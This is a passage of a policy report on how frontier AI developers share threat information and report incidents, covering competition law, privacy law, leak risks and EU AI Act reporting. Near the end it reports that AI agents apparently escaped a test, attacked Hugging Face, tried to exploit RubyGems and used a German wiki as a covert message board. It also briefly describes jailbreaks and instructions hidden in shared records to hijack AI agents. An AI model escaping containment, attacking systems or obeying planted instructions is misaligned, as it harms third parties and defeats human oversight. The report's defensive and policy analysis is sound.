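A developer or the FMF could also ask DOJ to review a specific plan under its business review procedure. DOJ replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The FTC offers advisory opinions for a similar purpose.

DOJ has used this procedure to review threat sharing before. In 2000 it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, that it did not intend to challenge an exchange of cybersecurity information. In 2014 it gave a similar answer to CyberPoint, a company that planned a platform for sharing threat data.

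As of November 2025, frontier developers had apparently not asked for such a letter. Felstead suggests they may fear that DOJ would refuse to answer, which would leave them more exposed than before. Woodward's invitation has reduced that risk. DOJ could still change its mind after issuing a favourable letter. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, the states or the European Commission, although a court might find its reasoning persuasive.

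The FMF's agreement would suit this procedure well because the FMF can say exactly what members may share and how they may use it. A request should include difficult cases, such as a capability result for an unreleased model, since DOJ's view on malicious network addresses is already known. DOJ normally publishes its letters and the requests behind them, so outsiders would also learn more about the agreement than the FMF has disclosed. In Europe, the FMF could ask the Commission for the informal guidance it offers on new questions about Article 101.

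## Confidentiality, privacy and the security of shared material

A developer can do harm by sharing a record even when competition law clearly allows it. The record could reveal the developer's secrets or help someone sue the developer. It could also expose an innocent person or reach an attacker who can use it.

### Trade secrets and non-disclosure terms

Suppose the developer in the hospital example wants to share the jailbreak the attackers used. If it sends 50 versions of the prompt and marks the ones its classifier blocked, a reader can work out roughly what the classifier blocks. With the classifier's score for each version, the reader could work this out almost exactly. The shared material might also name a customer whose stolen API key the attackers used, or reveal how an unreleased model performed when staff tried the jailbreak on it.

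US and EU law both treat information as a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that emails its classifier's design to a rival without conditions could lose the right to stop the rival from using it, but the protection can survive if the rival first agrees to keep the design confidential.

A non-disclosure agreement normally states what is confidential, who may see it, what they may do with it and how long they must keep it confidential. It usually exempts anything the recipient already knew, developed independently or has to disclose by law. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says it designed its exchange's legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property, but it has not published its non-disclosure terms.

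The exemption for independent work can be hard to apply. A recipient may already be building a similar classifier when the record arrives. If it launches a month later, the sender may suspect copying, and the recipient will need dated design documents to show otherwise. A cautious company may therefore prefer not to receive some details.

The simplest safeguard is to leave sensitive details out of reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes "differential disclosure", in which the content of a report depends on who receives it. Other developers would learn how someone used a model dangerously, but not the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. Only governments would receive information about how developers build their models.

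In the hospital case, the developer could send the prompts that worked and omit the blocked ones and the scores. It could also leave out the name of the stolen key's owner, which rivals do not need, and warn the owner directly. But without the blocked prompts, the recipients would lose useful evidence of which defences already work.

### Lawsuits and reporting duties

A record that explains how a safeguard failed is also an admission, and if the hospital sued the developer, the hospital's lawyers would want to know when the developer's staff learned of the weakness and what they did about it. A non-disclosure agreement would not keep the record out of a US court. Each side in a civil case must produce relevant documents that it possesses or controls, and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that control includes a legal right to obtain documents from someone else.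 Storing the record with the FMF would therefore not keep it from the hospital's lawyers.

Deletion dates are not a reliable protection either. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

Developers take the greatest legal risk when they disclose a danger before anyone has a fix. Participants in an expert workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggested safe harbours for such disclosures, because developers without protection from legal and reputational consequences may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Kolt and colleagues also favour safe harbours, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds data poisoning to the attacks that existing antitrust safe harbours may not cover.

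A safe harbour could go too far if sharing a record made a developer immune from claims over the incident, because a careless company could then escape liability by sending one. A narrower rule would stop the hospital from using the shared record as evidence, but let it prove the same facts from the developer's original logs and test results. The developer would then be no worse off for having warned others, and the hospital could still win its case.

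Removing the sender's name reduces the risk to the sender's reputation, but Kolt and colleagues note that readers may be able to identify a developer from the tests it describes. In an exchange with six members, each recipient already knows that the sender is one of the other five companies.

Sharing can also create a duty to report, because many reporting deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident. If the developer tells a rival that the hospital's attackers also used the rival's model, the rival may have to notify an authority. The FMF objects to sharing forums that trigger such duties. Its objection is reasonable for the act of sharing, which should not count as a report or as an admission that one is due. But it is a poor reason to excuse a company from reporting a death it learned about from a competitor.

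Broad duties to disclose can discourage companies from looking for problems as well as from sharing them. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who must disclose the results of safety tests may test less rigorously.

### When a record contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means any information that relates to an identifiable person. An email address with someone's name in it qualifies, and a network address can too if the company holding it has lawful means of finding out who used it. A prompt is personal data if the company can link it to its writer, or if it describes another identifiable person, such as a hospital patient.

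Data may still be personal after the sender replaces names with codes, a technique called pseudonymisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered this issue in a dispute over a failed Spanish bank. An EU body had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation, then sent some of the comments, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. A recipient with no realistic way of identifying the people concerned may be free to treat it as anonymous.

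The court held, however, that if the sender can identify people when it collects their data, it must tell them who will receive that data. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR defines personal data in the same words. An AI developer that plans to share coded account data should therefore say in its privacy notice that other developers may receive it.

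The court also held that a personal opinion by nature relates to its author. A prompt in which a user argues for a political cause could therefore be personal data even if the prompt is not about the user.

A company also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for sending personal data to another company. The most suitable is usually "legitimate interests", because attackers will not consent and a voluntary exchange does not fulfil a legal obligation. To rely on this basis, the company must show that it has a genuine interest, that the transfer is necessary for that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble names network security and fraud prevention as examples.

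In the hospital case, the developer could justify sending the addresses of the two servers that all 12 accounts used. It would struggle to justify sending full conversation logs, because a shorter record would serve the same purpose. The recipient needs its own legal basis for searching its accounts. If the record leaves the EU, the sender must also meet the GDPR's rules on foreign transfers, for example by using standard contract terms.

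Under the GDPR, sharing health information requires a justification beyond legitimate interest, so the developer should remove anything about patients before it sends the record. The GDPR also restricts private databases of criminal offences. How far this restriction applies to unproven suspicions is disputed, which gives companies another reason to describe what an account did without calling its owner a criminal.

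### What US communications law allows

In the US, the main limit on sharing is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. According to Colorado Lawyer, the Act generally bars certain service providers from disclosing the contents of users' stored communications to anyone. They may give other records, such as account details, to private parties but generally not to the government, according to EFF's *Privacy*.

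The Act covers services that let users send or receive communications and services that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies provide at least one of these types of service and that prompts and answers are "contents" under the Act. Panellists in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots. A federal agent also relied on the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. As of mid-2026, no reported decision appeared to have settled the matter, according to Colorado Lawyer.

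A developer might reply that users address their messages to the developer itself, so it does not carry them to someone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that the Act does not protect records from the government when a party to the communication holds them. Pfefferkorn, however, points out that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years. That precedent makes a prompt a communication, but it does not fully settle what the receiving company may do with the prompt.

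If the Act applies, a developer needs an exception before it can send a rival the attackers' prompts. One exception allows disclosure with the user's consent, which a company could seek in its terms of service. Another allows disclosure necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property, which fits an attack on the developer's systems better than an attack on a third party such as a hospital. The 2015 cyber-sharing law, while it remains in force, gives developers another way to share prompts used for hacking.

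US and EU law therefore protect different things, as the hospital record shows.

| Item in the record | Under the GDPR | Under the Stored Communications Act, if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers' email address | Personal data if it leads to a person | A non-content record that a rival may receive |
| A user's prompt with all names removed | May no longer be personal data for the recipient | Still contents, so the sender needs an exception |
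| A summary of what one user asked | Depends on whether the recipient can identify the user | Probably still contents |
| A test prompt that the developer's staff wrote to show the same weakness | Usually not personal data | Not a user's communication |

The summary probably counts as contents because the Act defines the term to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Removing names can therefore solve the European problem but leave the American one. A test prompt written by staff avoids most of both problems, but it takes time to write and may lose a detail that made the original prompt work.

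### Hashed identifiers and private matching

Companies sometimes hash an identifier, such as an email address or phone number, before they share it. A hash function turns the identifier into a string that looks random. The same input always produces the same string, so the recipient can hash its own customers' identifiers in the same way and look for matches.

In a 2024 blog post, FTC staff warned companies not to call hashed data anonymous. The agency had accused the online counselling service BetterHelp of sending hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would reverse the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned which people had sought counselling and used the information to target advertisements.

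Ordinary hashing does little to hide a guessable identifier, because anyone can hash all the possible values and look for a match. A computer that tests a billion hashes per second can try all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds, and all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in about four. Email addresses are more varied, but an attacker can start with lists from past data breaches.

Members of an exchange can add a secret key when they compute the hashes, so that outsiders who steal the hashes cannot test guesses about the original data. Every member that holds the key can still test such guesses.

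Private set intersection lets a recipient learn which of its own accounts are on a sender's list without seeing the rest of the list.

1. Both companies use the same public rule to turn each identifier into a number. Suppose an attacker's email address becomes 3.
2. The sender raises the number to a secret power, say 5, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Since 3⁵ is 243, the remainder is 13. It sends 13 to the recipient.
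3. The recipient does the same to its own customers' numbers with a different secret power, say 7. If the attacker is a customer, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves 2. It sends 2 to the sender.
4. Each company applies its secret power to the number it received. The recipient calculates 13⁷ and the sender calculates 2⁵. Both leave a remainder of 9.
5. The sender returns its result, and the recipient sees that the two agree.

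The results match because the order of the two powers does not matter. Real systems use numbers far too large for either company to work out the other's secret power. The recipient could still submit guessed addresses as if they were its customers', so the sender has to limit how many it accepts. The sender also learns how many accounts the recipient checked, which could reveal the size of the recipient's business unless the recipient adds dummy entries.

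| What the sender shares | Who can trace it to a person | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw identifiers | Anyone who sees them | A mistake exposes innocent people to every recipient |
| Ordinary hashes | Anyone who can guess the value | Little more protection than raw identifiers |
| Hashes with a shared key | Any member that holds the key | One careless member can expose everyone's data |
| Private set intersection | The recipient, but only for its own matching accounts | Both companies must run the system, and it finds only exact matches |
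| Behaviour patterns | Usually nobody, unless the pattern is very distinctive | More false matches |

None of these methods keeps a matched account anonymous to the recipient, since the purpose of matching is to find the account. Sharing behaviour patterns intrudes least on privacy, so a developer could share a pattern first and use private matching for identifiers only if a recipient finds suspicious accounts.

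### Leaks and insiders

A shared collection of jailbreaks is more valuable to a thief than any one company's collection, because it contains working attacks on several companies' models. Gekker and colleagues recommend treating the sharing system as a high-value asset, since a breach could increase the risks the system is meant to reduce. No leak from the FMF's exchange has become public, so the likelihood of one can't be estimated from past incidents.

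Findings about dangerous capabilities can also help an attacker. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines exchanges between government AI safety institutes. It notes that testers often need special methods to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and that these methods would also help someone misuse the model. Even a test result alone can direct malicious actors to a line of research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

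Thurnherr proposes that the institutes share evaluation standards and definitions of incidents by default, but decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods. They would withhold detailed reports on cyber incidents at frontier developers, because these could reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model. The choice is harder for frontier developers, because the same details could help a rival discover that the intruders had also entered its network.

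Insiders are a risk even if every company's network is secure. Suppose six companies each give 50 employees access to the collection, and each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking something from it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If each company limits access to five people, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. But such a need-to-know list may leave out the engineer who would have recognised an attack, and a warning that arrives at night may wait until morning.

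Companies can also limit what a single leak exposes. Each sender could keep its working jailbreaks on its own systems and give the exchange only a searchable index. Recipients would request individual items, and the sender would log each request and block bulk downloads. The sender could also give each recipient a slightly different copy to help trace a leak.

For the most dangerous jailbreaks, the sender could run the attack on the recipient's model and share only the result. The recipient would learn whether its safeguards hold without the prompt ever leaving the sender. However, the recipient would have to trust a competitor to test its model, and it could not use the prompt to train better defences.

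### How early to share an unfixed flaw

A developer that finds a jailbreak has to decide whether to tell other companies before they can block it, and sometimes before the developer can block it itself. Publishing too early gives attackers a working method, but waiting leaves other companies undefended if attackers already have it.

Suppose a developer could send a jailbreak to five rivals ten days before its own fix is ready, and each day that a rival's model remains unprotected causes 1 unit of harm. If the rivals can block the jailbreak at once, early sharing prevents 50 units of harm. If a leak during those ten days would cause 1,000 units, early sharing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of a leak, because 5% of 1,000 is 50.

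If nobody seems to be using the jailbreak, the harm per unprotected day may be only 0.02 units. Early sharing would then prevent 1 unit of harm, and the acceptable extra leak risk falls to 0.1%. Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is therefore the best reason to share the flaw quickly.

The developer could share a jailbreak record in different levels of detail with different recipients. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted to do this with information about risks, sharing high-level insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

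| Release | Content | Recipients | What the delay or limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | A warning that a type of safeguard has failed | Security leads at all member companies | They can increase monitoring but cannot test for the flaw |
| Within days | A description of the technique | Named safety staff | Staff have to rebuild the attack themselves |
| After the sender's fix | The working prompts | Staff who build safeguards | Attackers may have days or weeks of use on other models |
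| After the other companies' fixes | A public account | Anyone | Developers outside the exchange get the warning last |

The public release needs a deadline, because otherwise one slow company could keep everyone else uninformed indefinitely. At the second stage, the developer could also privately warn non-members if tests show the technique works on their models.

### False and planted records

Some records will be wrong by accident, and Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may also misreport deliberately. An attacker who took over a member's account could do more damage by adding a university's network address to a list of malicious servers, so that other companies block its students. The attacker could also hide instructions in a sample prompt, hoping that an AI agent processing the record will follow them. There is no publicly known case of a planted record in the FMF's exchange.

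A digital signature proves that a record was signed with a particular member's key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true or that the key's owner sent it. Recipients therefore need to test jailbreaks in isolation, keep untrusted text away from agents that can take actions, and check indicators against their own logs.

They could also require a second company to confirm an indicator, but this would delay or block some valid warnings. If each of six developers has an independent 30% chance of spotting a new campaign in its first week, at least one will spot it 88% of the time, but at least two will do so only 58% of the time. A strict two-source rule would therefore hold back warnings about roughly a third of the campaigns found that week. It would also reject reports of any attack that affects only one company's model.

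Anonymous records are harder to check because recipients cannot consider the sender's past accuracy. FMF staff could verify the sender's identity and pass on the record without the name, along with a note on how reliable the sender's earlier records were. The FMF has only six members, so even that note might reveal the sender.

A reasonable compromise is to require stronger evidence for more serious actions. One signed record would be enough for a recipient to start monitoring an account or ask for more identification, but closing the account would require evidence from the recipient's own service. Recipients could then act on a warning within minutes, and an innocent customer targeted by a planted record would face an identity check rather than lose their account.

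## What the EU AI Office must be told, and what it can pass on

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) choose which threats to tell each other about, but they have less choice about what to tell the EU AI Office. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Office, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out what a report should contain and when it is due. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a developer to tell its rivals about an incident, so they learn of it only if the developer warns them voluntarily, the news becomes public, or the AI Office passes it on.

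### Which events a developer has to report

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in capability and could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must track, document, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They may also have to inform national authorities.

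Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most leading US developers have signed the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The reporting rules are in Commitment 9 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk.

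Because indirect causes count, a developer may have to report harm that its users caused. In the hospital example, the attackers broke into the network and the model only helped them. Under the Code, the developer should report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model's involvement led to the harm. That is easy to judge if the model wrote the malicious code. If the model only translated an email the attackers sent to hospital staff, the developer has to consider whether the attack would have happened anyway.

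The word "irreversible" narrows the definition. If the hospital restores its systems from backups within a day, the disruption may be serious but not irreversible.

The rules are less clear on cyberattacks. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the Act's list of harms has no such category, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority. A breach that harms nobody's health or property may therefore fall outside the definition, despite the deadline. The worst harm from stolen weights, for example, may come months later, when someone uses the model. A developer could argue that it need not report the theft yet, but this would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

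### What a report contains and when it is due

The Code sets four deadlines for the first report, except in exceptional circumstances. Each runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
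| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, so the deadlines do not follow the severity of the harm. A likely reason is that an attack may still be spreading, and authorities can limit the damage if they hear about it quickly.

A complete report has nine items. The initial report needs only the first seven, and the developer can note which facts it doesn't yet have. The developer must leave out anything that other EU laws prevent it from disclosing, which could include patients' names.

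| Item | Possible content in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | The attack began on 1 March and ended the next day |
| 2. Harm and victims | The attackers copied patient records |
| 3. Chain of events | They used a jailbreak, had the model write malicious code, and entered the network |
| 4. Model | The name and version |
| 5. Material that documents its involvement | A description of the logs from the attackers' 12 accounts |
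| 6. The developer's response | It closed the accounts and adjusted a classifier |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other hospitals and AI developers |
| 8. Root cause | The prompts and outputs, and why the safeguards failed |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Similar accounts had tried and failed in February |

Suppose the attack takes place on 1 March 2027 and the hospital restores its systems within a day. The developer's investigators find the attackers' accounts a week later and treat the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach.

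| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | The developer learns that its model helped the attackers |
| 13 March | Last day for the first report |
| 10 April and 8 May | Updates are due, because the developer must send one at least every four weeks |
| 20 May | The developer resolves the incident |
| 19 July | Last day for the final report, 60 days after resolution |
| 19 July 2032 | Earliest date on which the developer may delete the records it made for the final report |

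If the attack had permanently disrupted the hospital's operations, the first report would have been due on 10 March.

The week between the attack and its discovery does not count towards the deadline, so a developer that monitors its service badly gets more time to report. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents to them.

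A reporting deadline can pass before the developer learns of the harm. Suppose the developer learns on 20 March that a patient died because the attack delayed treatment. It has ten days to report a death, counted from the day it learned of the model's involvement in the incident. On a literal reading, that period ended on 18 March, before it knew about the death. The Code does not cover this case. Waiting for the update on 10 April would be hard to reconcile with the Act's rule against undue delay, so the developer should report the death at once.

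An incident is resolved when the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer therefore largely controls when the 60 days start, but it gains little by delaying because it must keep sending updates until the incident is resolved.

Even a complete report might be of little use to another developer's investigators. None of the nine items specifically requires the attackers' server addresses or payment details. The root cause analysis should contain the jailbreak, but the developer can leave that analysis out of the first report. If the analysis is slow, the AI Office might not receive it until 19 July, 133 days after the developer found the accounts.

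### Reporting is not an admission

The Code's recitals, which explain the reasons behind its commitments, state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm network act legal compares this to the GDPR's data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty. Its *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

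This lets a developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies report it without conceding that it did anything wrong. But the AI Office can still investigate the facts in the report, and the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recital in a voluntary code also would not stop the hospital from suing.

Meeting the Code's deadlines does not guarantee compliance, since the Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence. A developer that has all the facts about an attack on the first day but reports on the fifth might still have caused undue delay.

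### Learning from a rival's incident

Several of the Code's measures require signatories to consider what has happened to other companies' models. When a signatory identifies the risks of its own model, it must consider information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses (Measure 2.1). An incident involving a similar model can also be a reason for the signatory to reassess its safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risks (Measure 1.3), or to update its own model's safety report (Measure 7.6).

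No measure in the Code requires the company that had the incident to tell other developers. The Code defines a similar model by the public and private information available to the signatory, so the signatory's duties depend on what it knows. If the developer in the hospital case tells only the AI Office, a rival with the same weakness will have no information about the incident to consider.

The Code lists eleven example methods for monitoring a model after release, including user feedback, bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and searches of public forums. The list does not include exchanging information with other developers. The closest example is scientific study of the model with academics, civil society, regulators or independent researchers. But these are only examples, so a signatory could count the FMF exchange as part of its monitoring.

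Recital (e) comes closer. It recognises the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and says that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about systemic risks. That statement directly follows a sentence about downstream companies, academics and civil society, so it is unclear whether it covers agreements between rival developers. Either way, a recital creates no duty to sign one.

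The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, and it allows them to use estimates "produced with other providers". Discussing such forecasts with rivals carries more risk under competition law than sharing threat information does, yet the Code encourages it more explicitly.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter. Its drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments. They could have later merged commitments without changing their substance, so the lower number is not evidence that they removed a duty to share information with rivals.

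Reporting duties triggered by new information may discourage developers from sharing it. Suppose the developer tells a rival about the hospital attack through the FMF, and the rival finds that its own model has the same weakness. The rival may then have to update its safety report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The update must explain how and why the report changed, which could reveal the first developer's incident. These duties also give the rival a reason to prefer not to know about the attack, although its users would then remain exposed to it.

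A company could also learn about a weakness in a rival's model from independent testers' published findings, even if the rival had told nobody about it. Signatories must give some testers free access to their most capable models, and generally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They may delay it longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

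### What the AI Office can send back

Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of independent experts who advise it, and from other initiatives the AI Office endorses for this purpose (the Code's example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes). This information can reach signatories directly or through publication, so the AI Office could use one company's incident report to warn the other signatories privately.

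A developer can prompt this by using item 7 of its report to recommend a warning. The AI Office is also well placed to combine reports. If three companies each report one unusual attack, it may be the only organisation that can see that the attacks are related.

But signatories only have to consider the warning when they identify risks, and the Code sets no deadline for acting on it or replying. They must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model and when something undermines their earlier conclusions. They normally have to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A security team would probably act on an urgent warning much sooner.

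Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information it receives, as well as its own investigations and public security. The Code confirms that this applies to information signatories send to the AI Office. However, under the same article, these confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations regarding "the dissemination of warnings". The AI Office can therefore warn other companies, but it has to choose carefully which details to include.

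The table applies these rules to the hospital report. Its answers are interpretations, because no public decision has addressed how Article 78 applies to such a warning.

| Information | Could the AI Office send it to other developers? |
|---|---|
| The type of safeguard that failed | Yes, in general terms |
| The attackers' server addresses, if the developer included them | Probably, since they are not the developer's secret, but data protection rules may apply |
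| The working jailbreak | Perhaps to selected safety staff, if it does not reveal how the developer's safeguards work |
| The developer's name | Probably not, unless it is already public or the warning would be useless without it |
| Results and release plans for an unreleased model | No, except for a general description of the danger |

Removing the developer's name from a warning may not hide its identity, because a warning about a particular kind of coding agent could point to only one or two companies. The AI Office could wait until it can combine several incidents in one warning, but other developers would remain unprotected until then. It could instead ask the developer for permission to share more. The developer might agree readily, because it has already had to disclose the incident to the regulator and may gain goodwill by helping others.

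The AI Office could also endorse the FMF as a source of information under Measure 2.1, which would require signatories to take account of any warning the FMF sent them. This would be most useful if the FMF also sent warnings to signatories outside its membership. But the FMF already objects to sharing that triggers regulatory duties, and its members might share less if its warnings had that effect.

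### Near misses

If the developer closes the attackers' accounts before they reach the hospital's network, the event is a near miss. The Act does not mention near misses, as *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out. Hennis finds the term in three of the Code's measures, on framework reviews, risk identification and safety report updates, and considers them a second, lower tier of tracking.

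This overstates how systematic the tracking is, since none of the three measures requires a signatory to record every near miss. Hennis's count also leaves out item 9 of an incident report, which gives near-miss data as an example of the patterns to include. The AI Office receives near-miss data under that item only if a serious incident has also occurred.

Suppose four developers each have 25 near misses in a year because of the same weakness, and one of them also has a serious incident. That developer could include its 25 near misses in its incident report to the AI Office. The other 75 might never appear in an incident report, although they are the best evidence that the weakness affects the whole industry.

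The AI Office may learn of some near misses from updated safety reports. A developer has to update its report if a near miss seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. But the developer makes that judgement itself, and it only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office could also ask for near-miss data directly when it checks whether a company complies with Article 55.

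### Developers that have not signed

Five of the FMF's six members have signed the Code. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the Commission's list of signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so its reporting commitments are the same as those of OpenAI or Google.

Article 55 applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. A non-signatory with a model that the Act covers must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has not committed to the Code's nine items or fixed deadlines. The AI Office could use those deadlines as a guide when deciding whether a delay was undue.

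The difference between signatories and non-signatories is greater for warnings. Only signatories have committed to considering incidents involving similar models and information from the AI Office. With non-signatories, the AI Office would have to rely on their general duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks.

### Practice since August 2026

The Article 55 duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission published a standard template for incident reports under Article 55 in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes a separate template for high-risk AI systems under Article 73. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft of that template in September 2025.

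The AI Office can also learn about incidents from sources other than the developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and a complaints procedure for companies that build products on another company's model. The general complaints tool excludes breaches of Article 55, so a rival that suspects an unreported incident has no dedicated channel.

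In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

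Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents that show whether a provider complies, and the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model. These powers could help the AI Office find incidents that a provider never reported, but only if it already has some idea of what to ask for.

OpenAI has filed at least one incident report with the AI Office, about its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about recent hacking incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

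Accounts differ on whether OpenAI also reported that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) connected the report to the wiki. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier was discussing the wiki, but in his quoted remarks he did not specify which incident the report concerned, so he may have meant the attack on Hugging Face.

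The answer would help show how OpenAI interprets its duty. Hennis accepts that OpenAI reported the wiki case but argues that the case hardly meets the Act's definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. He thinks companies can report such borderline events more easily because they are assured that a report is not an admission. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that activity and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had done so.

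By October the Commission considered the voluntary answers from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had asked both for more detail about their incidents, according to a Euronews report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls this an investigation. At that point the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

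Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act may apply if the escape affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

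The Code makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to rely on the exemption. As signatories, they committed to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Code defines to include development before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If the exemption applies, the Commission could not fine a signatory for failing to report an escape during testing, even though the signatory would have broken its commitment.

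Even a prompt report may not help other developers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident, and that current reporting rules do not reliably lead to safety improvements at other companies. By early December 2026, the AI Office had not publicly warned other developers on the basis of an incident report, though it may have done so privately. It could publish, without naming any company, how many reports it receives each year, how many lead to warnings, and how long it takes to issue them.

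## Reporting and sharing with US and other authorities

A developer that reports an incident to the EU AI Office may also have to report it in the United States, where individual states set the reporting requirements. When Illinois became the third state to act, in July 2026, there was still no federal regulation of AI (McDonald Hopkins, *Big tech, meet big oversight*, 2026). Developers also voluntarily give federal agencies information, mostly about what their models can do and how their safeguards fail.

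### What three states require

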